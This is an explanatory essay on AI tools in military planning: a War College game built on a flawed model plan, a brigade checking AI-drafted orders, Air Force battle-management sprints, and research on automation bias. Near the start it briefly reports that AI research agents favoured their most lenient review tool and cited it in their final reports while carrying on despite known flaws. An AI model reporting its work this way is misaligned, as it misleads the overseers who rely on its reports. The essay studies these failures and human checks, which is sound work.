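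Model referees make it much faster to redo a wargame once somebody finds the error. At 20 minutes a turn, a staff could replay a whole COA with a three-hour march in the time that a staff working by hand needs for one turn. This greatly reduces the usual obstacle to a reset, the hours it takes to redo the work, but the staff still has to decide to start over. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), agents reviewed their own work and found many of the flaws that experts later raised, but they added caveats to their findings and carried on in the same direction. According to R&D World, they gave most weight to the most lenient of their review tools and cited it in their final reports.

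A staff under pressure can do the same with a fuel shortage, listing it as a risk on the slide without changing the supply plan. The shortage would then appear in the decision brief as already dealt with. To prevent this, the executive officer could refuse to close a turn until the person responsible for each finding has changed the plan or explained to the group why the plan can stand. For the march, that would mean replaying the approach at three hours, seeing the battalion reach the bridge with twenty minutes to spare, and sending someone to drive the track before the decision brief.

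## A flawed machine plan in an Army War College game

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), published in Military Strategy Magazine, describes a game at the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, which educates senior officers. In the Fort Leavenworth trials a model judged the plans, but in this game a team took its plan from a model and then had to make it work.

### Thirty minutes into play

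The game took place on 18 July 2025, during a course for officers on the staffs of theater armies, the headquarters that direct Army forces across a region. It centred on US Army Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. When they allowed it, still early in the game, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution.

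Donovan's plan did not account for resource limits, but it looked valid and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised the resources could not support it. One of them said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, this reliance on the machine delayed the changes the team needed and nearly made it lose the game.

The game offers evidence both for and against the Army's checkpoints. The plan had looked fine to the officers when they read it, but half an hour of play revealed the fault, because a team that has to carry out a plan soon finds out what it lacks. Yet even with that evidence in front of the team, at least one officer answered by citing the machine's approval. A check corrects an error only if people act on what it finds, and here they acted late. If that officer had been running the session, the plan might have gone forward.

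The remark is weak evidence by itself. It came from one person, who may have been explaining how the team got into trouble as much as defending the plan. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report what the others replied, how long the delay lasted, or how a team without Donovan fared. They call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential" and think it suggests how people are likely to behave if they aren't trained and the models don't improve.

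The War College already knew why Donovan might produce such a plan. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports on a week-long game in late May 2025, about seven weeks earlier. Staff found that Donovan did not calculate, so when they asked for a movement time, it guessed one from its data. It also reasoned poorly about geography and could not recall earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. The programme that paid for the licences could not pay for further development, so the faults remained.

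Much of this depended on the model. A system from late 2026 can run calculations instead of guessing, so it would probably detect that a plan needs more ships than the order provides. It still could not account for a limit that nobody had written down, such as ammunition that a commander had promised to another headquarters by telephone.

### The subject nobody raised

On 1 July 2025, students on the basic course for Army strategists had to propose a US policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. They also used Donovan. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply adopted it. But neither the scenario, the students' papers nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which China claims and which a US-China crisis could easily involve.

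The lead facilitator noticed the gap and remarked that student proposals had stopped addressing Taiwan since it dropped out of the news. The facilitator could see this because earlier classes had written about Taiwan. A reviewer with only the proposal could have found every sentence correct and still missed the gap.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason their way to anything unprecedented, however they are prompted. One exercise can't establish that, and Taiwan is a poor example of an unprecedented subject, since analysts have written about it for decades and any large model has been trained on some of their work. A simpler explanation is that Donovan worked from the scenario and the students' material, and nobody asked it what they had left out. The article doesn't mention anyone asking. A stronger model might raise the point unprompted. But if a model doesn't mention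 a subject that the staff hasn't thought of, the staff can't tell whether the subject is irrelevant or the model has missed it too.

### What reaches the commander at the decision brief

The War College team had to play its plan in the game, but a commander at a decision brief judges a plan from a summary of other people's work, without anyone playing it out.

The staff first screens the COAs. Army doctrine requires each one to be feasible, meaning that the unit can carry it out with the time, space and resources it has, as well as acceptable, suitable, complete and clearly different from the others. A COA that fails should never reach the comparison, and Donovan's plan should have failed on feasibility. Staff officers then score the remaining COAs in the decision matrix, using criteria that the executive officer weights to reflect the commander's guidance. If the staff cannot agree on which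 COA to recommend, the executive officer decides.

In the brief, the staff covers the higher commander's intent, the state of the unit's own forces, the enemy, and the ground. It presents each COA's assumptions, wargame results, advantages, and disadvantages, then gives its recommendation. The commander can approve a COA, change one, or reject them all and have the staff develop new ones. The staff must wargame a changed COA again. Once the commander decides, the staff sends a third warning order and the companies start preparing for the chosen COA.

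A matrix for the river-crossing example might look like this. The better COA in each row gets 2 points and the other gets 1. The staff then multiplies the points by the weight.

| Criterion | Weight | Staff's reason | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 90 minutes against two hours | 2 | 1 |
| Surprise | 2 | The forest hides the column | 2 | 1 |
| Simplicity | 2 | A paved road is easier to follow | 1 | 2 |
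| Supply | 2 | Fuel trucks do better on pavement | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | | 14 | 13 |

Each row follows from the reason given for it, and the staff recommends the northern COA. But the northern march actually takes three hours. With that figure, the two speed scores swap, and the southern COA wins 16 to 11.

A commander who dislikes a margin of one point may ask what happens if speed matters less. With a weight of 2 for speed, the COAs tie at 12, and with a weight of 1 the southern COA wins 11 to 10. The question starts a discussion about how important speed is, but that discussion can't reveal that the northern route isn't faster, because all of these scores are calculated as if it were. With the correct time, the southern COA wins whatever weight speed has.

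Doctrine warns planners not to draw firm conclusions from totals of subjective scores and suggests comparing the COAs criterion by criterion. This guards against false precision, but it doesn't correct the speed row, which is itself wrong. The matrix also only ranks COAs against each other, so a plan that runs out of fuel, or reaches the bridge at 0630 instead of 0500, can still come first if nobody caught the problem at the screening.

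Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, gives an older example of sound analysis based on false numbers. In Vietnam, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors. Gallitelli cites a history in which only 2% of American commanders thought the count an effective measure, yet it stayed in the reports. A staff can keep using an AI agent's figures out of the same habit, even though the agent doesn't inflate them to win promotion.

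The commander sees the 2 and the 1 in the speed row, and perhaps the 90 minutes, but not the 20 kilometres an hour behind that figure, the COAs the staff dropped before the comparison, or an argument that ended before the brief. If agents did the work, the commander also doesn't see their instructions, such as the wording of a wargame prompt, or the answers the staff discarded.

### How often people accept wrong advice

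How much this matters depends on how readily people question what a machine gives them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, then received advice that was right or wrong at random. The instructions attributed the advice to an algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving the advice.

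That figure covers good advice as well as bad, and many participants had reason to take advice. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. The more informative result is that participants with a middling knowledge of AI relied on it most. They changed their answer after an algorithm's advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most.

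Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets, who will become Army officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice and the civilians in 9.0%. Those trials include ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

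Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 44% of the time, and conclude that the cadets were no less averse to algorithms than the other group. But the totals behind that figure match the number of all the easier trials with AI advice, so the 44% seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. That makes it a poor measure of distrust.

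Kahn and colleagues also found that the cadets switched at about the same rate for a human analyst as for an algorithm, but nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing. They take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets knew. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description had no bearing on its accuracy. Wargaming a COA similarly makes it look tested, even if the wargame used the wrong march time.

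People accept far more wrong advice when they can consult the machine before they answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants had a chatbot they could consult, which confidently gave the obvious wrong answer for about half the puzzles. They opened the chat for a little over half the puzzles, and when they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while people with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence 11.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

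Machine advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested this with a model that was usually wrong on the questions, so relying on it could not count as sensible delegation. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people admitted ignorance in 44% of answers when they worked alone and 3% when they had the model. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. A staff that admits it doesn't know how long the track takes has a reason to send somebody to drive it, but a figure of 90 minutes on a slide removes that reason.

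Those experiments test advice on a single question, but officers who review an agent's work have to judge a finished product. The closest experiment to that is on software. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete short tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The defective code still passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. The programmers repaired 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

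In 65 of the 71 cases the programmers did something beyond the required check, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, an agent asked to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases the programmers produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in nine of those the defect survived because they misread the evidence or failed to make the repair. The War College officer who had just watched the plan fail, and cited the machine, was in a similar position to the programmers in those nine cases.

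Programmers also stayed alert only briefly after seeing the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the pattern holds for staffs, a team that catches an agent's fuel error in one turn of a wargame may be trusting the agent again two turns later.

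A clearer display of the agent's work may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people checked an agent that operated a computer. With an ordinary record of its steps, they missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A decision brief with a slide of assumptions resembles that display.

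In all of these experiments, the participants knew that a machine had produced the advice, and nobody they trusted recommended it to them. A commander may instead hear the 90-minute figure from an operations officer who has been reliable for a year and who accepted it from an agent. The commander trusts the officer, and so may not apply whatever caution he or she has about machines.

### Training, accountability and a view formed first

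Defenders of AI in staff work reply that soldiers differ from ordinary survey participants because they train, are accountable for the result, and have commanders who form their own view of the problem. There is some evidence for each of these points.

The best evidence for training is the gap between cadets and civilians. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. But Kahn and colleagues did not assign training at random, and they say they cannot prove it made the difference. The cadets also did better in practice, with 77% correct against 52%, though the gap in accepting wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Fewer than half of those invited took part.

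Among the programmers, advanced Python users fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no visible difference. An officer who knows logistics may therefore be a better check on an agent's supply plan than one who knows the agent. Seeing where earlier work failed may also help. After the programmers saw how their first three solutions had performed, their repair rate rose from 28% to 51%, although some of that gain may have come from getting used to the tasks. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly want planners to break models in training before using them in operations.

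Shaw and Nave tested something close to accountability. They paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each answer whether it was right. Rejection of wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, a large gain, but people still followed wrong advice more often than not. The paid group got 64.2% of puzzles right without the chatbot and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong. In the study of "I don't know" answers, payment raised accuracy only from 9% to 16%.

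These experiments may understate the effect of accountability, because a commander who may lose soldiers has much more at stake than 20 cents, and one of the programmers told Dissanayake and colleagues that a serious task would get more checking. They may also overstate it, because Shaw and Nave combined the payment with immediate feedback, so the two effects can't be separated. A staff doesn't learn whether its plan was right until the battalion reaches the river. The War College game gave its players feedback after thirty minutes, which is a good reason to test a plan in a game before briefing it.

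The evidence is most encouraging for having people form their own view before they see the AI's, though it is mixed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research in which people agreed with an AI system more often if they saw its decision before making their own. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews measures that require people to commit to a judgment first, and reports that these reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. However, in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, three measures meant to interrupt automatic acceptance did not reduce automation bias. Across five other studies, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Checking a march time from a slide takes about as much effort as calculating it.

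The aircraft experiments fit this pattern. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, and the civilian comparison group, who did little better than chance during practice, still rejected most wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people could consult the chatbot before they had an answer, and they followed four in five of its wrong answers. The tasks and the people differ too much to attribute the whole gap to when people saw the advice.

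The organisers at the War College had tried to make the team think first, but the machine's plan still swayed them. The article doesn't say whether the team had written its own plan by then, and a team that has only waited has nothing to compare with the machine's. Likewise, a commander needs a departure time of their own before the decision brief, to compare with the one on the slide.

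## A brigade that checked AI drafts section by section

Officers can also catch a model's mistake in a draft, before anyone briefs it. The staff of the 3rd Mobile Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, did this in April 2026 at the Joint Readiness Training Center (JRTC) at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Like the NTC, JRTC has a resident opposing force, nicknamed Geronimo.

Three captains from the brigade staff described the planning that same month in *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026). The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, answered reporters' questions on 25 June, and the Army published the transcript as *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026).

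The brigade had spent a year preparing. Staff sections such as intelligence and supply each built their own bot by giving a language model Army doctrine and the unit's procedures and formats. Bell and the captains don't name the models, so it is hard to judge which errors a newer model would avoid.

### From the division's order to the brigade's

When the division's order arrived, the staff fed it into a tool that listed the brigade's tasks, constraints, deadlines and command relationships. Lajeunesse and colleagues write that this was faster and less prone to error than doing it by hand, though they give no error count for either method. Officers still had to interpret and check the list.

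Such a list can leave out a task without anyone noticing. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes a technique in which each staff section, within ten minutes of receiving an order, takes a minute or two to tell the commander the main tasks and limits it has found. If the sections do this before they open the tool's list, they can compare the list with their own findings.

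A second tool drafted the mission analysis, so the operations officer went into that brief with a working document instead of a folder of marked-up notes. People still chose the essential tasks and judged the assumptions and risks.

The captains attach most importance to an episode twelve hours into one planning cycle. The lead plans officer talked through a complex defence for 20 minutes, covering the ground, routes, objectives and contingencies, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the talk, and thirty minutes later a model had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted first draft of the brigade's order.

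The plans officer could compare this draft with what he remembered saying, which readers of the slides that agents made at Fort Leavenworth could not do. But this comparison could only catch errors in turning his speech into text. If he mistakenly believed that the northern march to the bridge took 90 minutes, he would say that the column leaves at 0330, find 0330 in the draft and approve it.

The draft may also have come before the wargame. By the U.S. Army's rule of thumb, a staff has used about half its planning time when it finishes developing COAs. The twelfth hour of a 23-hour cycle is just past that midpoint, but Lajeunesse and colleagues don't give the hour of the wargame. If the draft did come first, the staff wargamed a plan that already looked like a finished order, which could have made officers reluctant to change it.

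Changing the plan at least took less work than usual. In most headquarters, one change means updating the timeline, task lists, synchronization matrix and rehearsal materials, and staffs spend much of their energy keeping these consistent. At Fort Polk, AI tools drafted these products and took over much of that work. In a March 2026 episode of *The Crucible*, the Joint Readiness Training Center's podcast, the center's observers had blamed poor planning products, including inconsistent graphics and a lack of version control, for much of the friction they see in battle.

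The U.S. Army advises staffs against filling in the matrix before the wargame. If they fill it in early, any change to the COA has to be made in every related cell, and any cell left with the old entry compounds the error. A tool that updates every cell reduces this danger, but it copies a wrong figure into every cell just as reliably.

### Courses of action made at the map

The brigade's plans officer built the courses of action by hand with the commander and the operations officer, without asking a model for any. They worked from the map, the enemy's positions and the commander's intent. People also remained responsible for setting that intent, choosing the decisive operation (the one that directly accomplishes the mission), authorizing fire, accepting risk and signing the order.

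Bell and his captains give different reasons for this. Bell told reporters that large language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The captains write that the work depends on imagination, a feel for the terrain and the enemy, and the commander's sense of acceptable risk, and that command responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Bell's reason will weaken as models get better at reading maps, but the captains' point about responsibility does not depend on how capable the model is.

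Neither Bell nor the captains describe a trial in which a model wrote courses of action and people found them worse. The Breaking Defense headline, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, therefore goes further than the evidence. The brigade also used AI in most other parts of its planning.

Writing the COAs by hand also made the later drafts easier to check, because several officers had worked out the plan against the terrain and could recognise a draft that departed from it. If a model had written the COAs, the section chiefs would have been checking AI drafts against an AI plan. The staff's COAs would have this advantage even if a model could write better ones.

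### Four kinds of error

Lajeunesse and colleagues list the errors they saw in AI output over the planning cycle:

- wrong unit designations
- inverted phase lines (lines on the map that units report crossing, so that headquarters can coordinate them)
- invented names for control measures, the lines, points and areas that organise movement and fire on a map
- travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes

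The invented names sounded plausible but were not in the original order. The captains warn that any of these errors in a published order could lead to soldiers firing on their own side, a missed meeting between units or a breakdown in timing. They write that the section chiefs, who head the staff's functional sections, caught the errors because they "refused to treat AI output as validated".

They made these corrections before publication, when they only had to change a draft. Nobody tested what would have happened if the errors had gone through, but it can be estimated from how the later checkpoints work.

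| Error | Who might notice it later | What a correction would have to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit designation | Battalion commanders at the confirmation brief, when two of them claim one task or nobody does | The brigade order and any preparations that the wrong battalion has begun |
| Inverted phase lines | Leaders at the rehearsal, if the terrain model follows the original map graphics | The brigade order, the battalion orders and any artillery fire tied to the lines |
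| Invented control measure | A battalion officer who tries to find it on the map, or the brigade commander at the backbrief | The brigade order and every unit that has copied the name |
| Wrong travel time | Planners at the wargame, if they recalculate it | The matrix, the choice of COA and every schedule, if nobody notices until the order is out |

A confirmation brief would catch a wrong unit designation with little time lost if that unit's commander is in the room, because the brief directly follows the order. It works less well for a unit outside the brigade. If a battalion has to pass through a neighbour's lines and the order names the wrong neighbour, the battalion commander may repeat the wrong name, and nobody present has a reason to object.

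Inverted phase lines are more dangerous. Suppose the artillery has to stop firing when a company crosses the nearer of two lines. If the order swaps their names, the guns will keep firing until the company reports crossing the farther line, and it may walk into its own side's shells before that. A confirmation brief wouldn't reveal the swap because its wording would match the order. A leader moving a marker across a terrain model would reach the lines in their real sequence and notice the swap, but by then the battalions would have written their own orders.

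A wargame might never expose any of the first three errors, because the staff plays the COA on the map and the errors may exist only in the wording of the order. It could expose an error in travel time, because the U.S. Army's guide says planners should use the wargame to confirm that movements are physically possible, for example by checking that they have used the right rates of march for restricted terrain. The guide also has tables of movement rates, so an officer can recalculate a time without relying on the draft. But a staff that takes the arrival time from the timeline and plays on from there will miss the error.

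An error of 30 to 60 minutes can look reasonable and still matter. If the march took an hour longer than planned, the battalion would reach the bridge at 0600, with 50 minutes to prepare for the enemy reserve instead of almost two hours.

### Named validators

A section chief can check for three of the four errors by comparing the draft's units, phase lines and control measures with the division's order or the brigade's own map. To check the fourth, a travel time, somebody has to redo the calculation with the distance, the surface and the type of vehicle. Lajeunesse and colleagues don't explain how the chiefs caught the wrong times.

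None of the listed errors is an omission, although omissions were the more common fault in the medical summaries described earlier. The tools may have left out nothing important, or the chiefs may have checked every line of a draft without noticing that a task was missing.

The captains recommend that other brigades set three rules before using any AI tool: one authoritative version of each product, a process for controlling versions, and a named validator who answers for the accuracy of each class of product, such as timelines or warning orders. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these rules is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. They don't say whether their own brigade had named validators at Fort Polk, and they credit the chiefs' training and discipline for catching the errors there.

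Naming a validator for each section solves a common problem with shared drafts, where each reader assumes that someone else has checked the difficult part. It also gives the staff someone to ask where a figure came from. But the same travel time appears in the timeline, the matrix, the artillery schedule and the supply plan. The fire support officer can verify that the guns open fire ten minutes before the battalion arrives, and the supply officer can verify that the fuel trucks follow an hour behind it. Both can then approve their products even though the arrival time is wrong. A brigade would also need a validator for each fact that several products share, such as a march time or the capacity of a crossing site, and that person would have to check the fact against evidence outside the draft.

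### A machine that asks the questions

In the fifth use of AI, the brigade's executive officer had a tool generate pointed questions for the staff about the plan and brought them to the synchronization meeting, where the sections fit their parts together. One was what the brigade's biggest vulnerability would be during a forward passage of lines, when one unit moves through another's positions to attack. Another was what would happen to the plan for artillery fire if the main attack got through the enemy's obstacles thirty minutes early.

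To answer the second question, the fire support officer has to work out which fires start at a fixed time and which start when a particular event happens. Fires that start at a fixed time could land on friendly troops who are ahead of schedule. Stating that the plan synchronizes fires with the attack would not require anyone to check each one. Shattuck and Woods similarly wanted commanders to apply their intent to hypothetical situations, and here a tool supplied the situations.

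A model's mistakes do less harm when it asks questions than when it drafts. A foolish question wastes a minute of the staff's time, while a false travel time in a draft can reach every schedule in the brigade. The executive officer could also drop unrealistic questions before the meeting, and officers had to supply the answers.

The method depends on what the staff already knows. Asking "What if the northern column is an hour late?" would show that the battalion at the bridge has little time to prepare, but not that the column will be late. To find that out, the executive officer would have to ask where the figure came from, such as who has driven the track, and an officer would have to admit that nobody has. Lajeunesse and colleagues say the questions made the staff more rigorous but give no example of one that changed the plan.

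According to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026), the brigade also used AI to look for weaknesses in its courses of action, which Bell calls red-teaming. Neither he nor his captains report what weaknesses it found.

### How the brigade spent the time it saved

The brigade took about 23 hours to produce each of three complete orders. Doctrine limits a staff to one-third of the available planning time, so a 23-hour cycle complies if the mission starts at least 69 hours after the division's order arrives. That leaves the battalions at least 46 hours.

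The speed of the warning order is less certain. Lajeunesse and colleagues write that the staff published a complete one within an hour of receiving the division's order, while Bell said that AI enabled the staff to issue one in less than thirty minutes. Both can be true, and Bell may have been describing the fastest case or a shorter order.

The missing half hour could matter to an organisation that relies on people to read drafts, because the section chiefs might have checked the text in that time. Nobody reports how much of the time went to generating the warning order and how much to reading it. A few officers can quickly check a first warning order that gives only the outline doctrine requires, but checking one with detailed tasks and movements takes longer.

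The staff spent a little over four hours wargaming on average, which Bell says was enough to play several branches and later phases of the plan. The U.S. Army's rule of thumb allots 30 to 35% of planning time, or seven to eight hours out of 23, to the wargame, the comparison of COAs and the commander's decision together. Four hours for the wargame alone therefore looks like what the full method requires, not a large surplus. It is still much better than what Garcia found at the NTC, where most staffs held no wargame.

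Bell attributes this to the time saved, but he gives no figure for how long the staff wargamed before it had the tools. Neither he nor the captains report what the wargames changed.

The battalions gained the most. Bell said a brigade's order for a defence at JRTC normally comes out about when Geronimo sends its reconnaissance forward, which leaves the battalions struggling to plan and dig in. His brigade finished its order 72 hours ahead. If that order also took 23 hours, the brigade used about a quarter of the total time, less than the third that doctrine allows.

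Breaking Defense reported that the battalions had their orders done 72 hours ahead, but in the transcript Bell is comparing brigade orders. When a brigade order is done 72 hours ahead, a battalion that follows the one-third rule takes 24 hours to plan and leaves its companies 48. The companies would have had all 72 hours if the battalion orders had been done that early.

The battalions put in every obstacle they had planned, refined their plans, rehearsed, and then added more obstacles. The defence held against three chemical attacks and robots that tried to breach it. Observers on *The Crucible* had said a few weeks earlier that rehearsals are often the first thing units cut when time is short, so rehearsing was a good use of the hours. Bell doesn't describe the rehearsals, and some may have been the scripted kind that the same observers call "dog and pony shows".

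The defence is weak evidence that the AI-assisted order was good. The brigade also brought more than 500 drones and new jamming equipment, and Bell credits disciplined infantry for much of its success. No similar brigade planned the same defence by hand for comparison.

### Errors that nobody counted

All this evidence comes from people who took part and had reason to think well of their own work. The captains' article appeared on 24 April, the same month as the rotation, and the observers who followed the brigade have not published their notes. The captains name the kinds of faults they found in the tools, which makes their article more credible than an account of success alone.

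The captains don't say how many errors the chiefs caught, how many drafts they read, or how many errors reached a published order. If the chiefs caught 40 errors, the method worked very well if they missed two and poorly if they missed 40, but the captains could have written the same article in either case. An error that got through could also have done no visible harm, or units could have blamed its effects on the ordinary confusion of a field exercise.

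A brigade could estimate how many errors it misses by having two officers check the same draft separately. If one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists, they have found 14 different errors. A common estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15, so about one error remains. This assumes that the second officer is as likely to find the errors the first one missed as the ones the first one found. But both officers tend to miss a travel time that is wrong but plausible, so more than one error probably remains.

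The brigade also had favourable network conditions. Lajeunesse and colleagues call the setting benign, connected and unclassified, and they warn that commercial models running on distant servers might not work in a war or might expose secrets. Bell describes a harder test, in which Geronimo jammed the brigade's communications and tried to locate them. His staff wired its command posts with cable, used a satellite link and moved every 18 to 30 hours, and Geronimo never located either post. The main command post, which did most of the planning, spent the first four days at an airfield in Alexandria before it moved into the training area. Neither account mentions the staff losing its tools while preparing an order.

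If that happened, the section chiefs would have to write the drafts they had expected to check. By the U.S. Army's rule of thumb, producing the order takes 15 to 20% of the planning time, or roughly four hours out of 23. The brigade spent about that long on its wargames, and a staff short of time would probably cut those to write the order. The captains advise units to find out which tools work with a poor connection and to practise planning without the tools.

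## Air Force sprints and Thunderforge

The 3rd Mobile Brigade gave its battalions most of the time it saved, and they used it to dig in and rehearse. Two other Pentagon programmes are meant to save time mainly so that commanders can act before the enemy does. The Air Force has tested planning tools since April 2025 in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Thunderforge, a programme of the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology), is developing agents for the planning staffs of the Pacific and European commands.

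The officers in the sprints are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. They have minutes to choose a course of action and no time to rehearse it, so the main check on a machine-generated option is the person who reads it before acting.

### Two weeks to build a tool

Each of the first three sprints focused on one decision, such as which weapon to use against a target. Programmers from several companies and an Air Force team spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for that decision while battle managers tried them out. To measure the results of the first sprint, the Air Force had crews work through a scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the prototypes (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Practice from the first scenario may explain part of their improvement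 with the prototypes.

The Air Force and its officers have reported these results for the first four events:

| Event | Decision | People alone | With the tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | What could be done about a target or other object | Baseline | Seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with people's |
| July 2025 | Which weapon to use | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Errors on par with people's |
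| September 2025 | A full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| May 2026 | All three in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | No rate published |

The speed gain depends on which steps are timed. The July times, eight seconds against 16 minutes, differ 120-fold and come from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the sprints. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, put the gain at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Neither explained what was timed, but a measure that stops when the options appear leaves out the time a person needs to judge them.

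That time matters because the tools produce so many options. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that in July, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, and a battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 17 hours to read one tool's solutions. The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager could read just the first few, but then a mistake in the ranking can hide a good option as easily as it promotes a bad one.

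### Two accounts of viability

In late September 2025, Claude told reporters that the options the AI tools produced "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a tool that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

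Just over three months later, the Air Force published what looks like the opposite result. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those made by people.

The two accounts describe different sprints. Claude was talking about the July event, where the tools chose weapons, while the 97% comes from the September event, where they built whole courses of action. He was also describing the tools' output in general, whereas the 97% is for the best tool from seven teams, and Henley gives no rates for the others. He did not claim that people did better. In July the tools were about as accurate as people, so both could have produced options that would not work.

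The tools may also have improved. Claude blamed the errors partly on the two-week schedule, and many of the July companies returned in September. In July, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of a tool's recommendations that were valid from 70% to more than 90%.

But the gap between 97% and 48% doesn't measure how much better a machine plans than an experienced staff. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and cyber-attacks. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews and tools received the same 20 or so pages of documents, but the company with the best tool had cleaned up every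 spreadsheet and reworked the text so that its software could use them. Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Neither Henley nor Ohlund explains who judged viability, by what rules, or on how many plans. A tool with 29 viable plans out of 30 would score 97%. If the judges worked from the same spreadsheets as the tools, they would have passed a plan based on a wrong missile range. The simulation could not fully model weather, so organisers introduced it by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The score may therefore be poor evidence of whether the tools had stopped sending infrared weapons into cloud.

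### When checking makes the plans worse

Claude concluded in September 2025 that people would have to check the options "for the foreseeable future". Checking makes sense when the reviewer can tell good plans from bad ones and replace the bad ones. But if a tool plans much better than its reviewer, the reviewer may reject good plans and replace them with worse ones.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 plans, and officers reject two thirds of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones. These rejection rates are invented, because the Air Force has published none. The officers replace each rejected plan with one of their own, which is viable 48% of the time. The table compares a tool whose plans are viable 70% of the time, as in July, with one at 97%, as in September.

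| | Tool viable 70% of the time | Tool viable 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans before review | 700 | 970 |
| Bad plans caught | 200 of 300 | 20 of 30 |
| Good plans wrongly rejected | 70 | 97 |
| Good plans among the replacements | 130 of 270 | 56 of 117 |
| Good plans after review | 760 | 929 |

The same officers add 60 good plans in the first case and lose 41 in the second. With these figures, review stops helping once about 86% of the tool's plans are viable.

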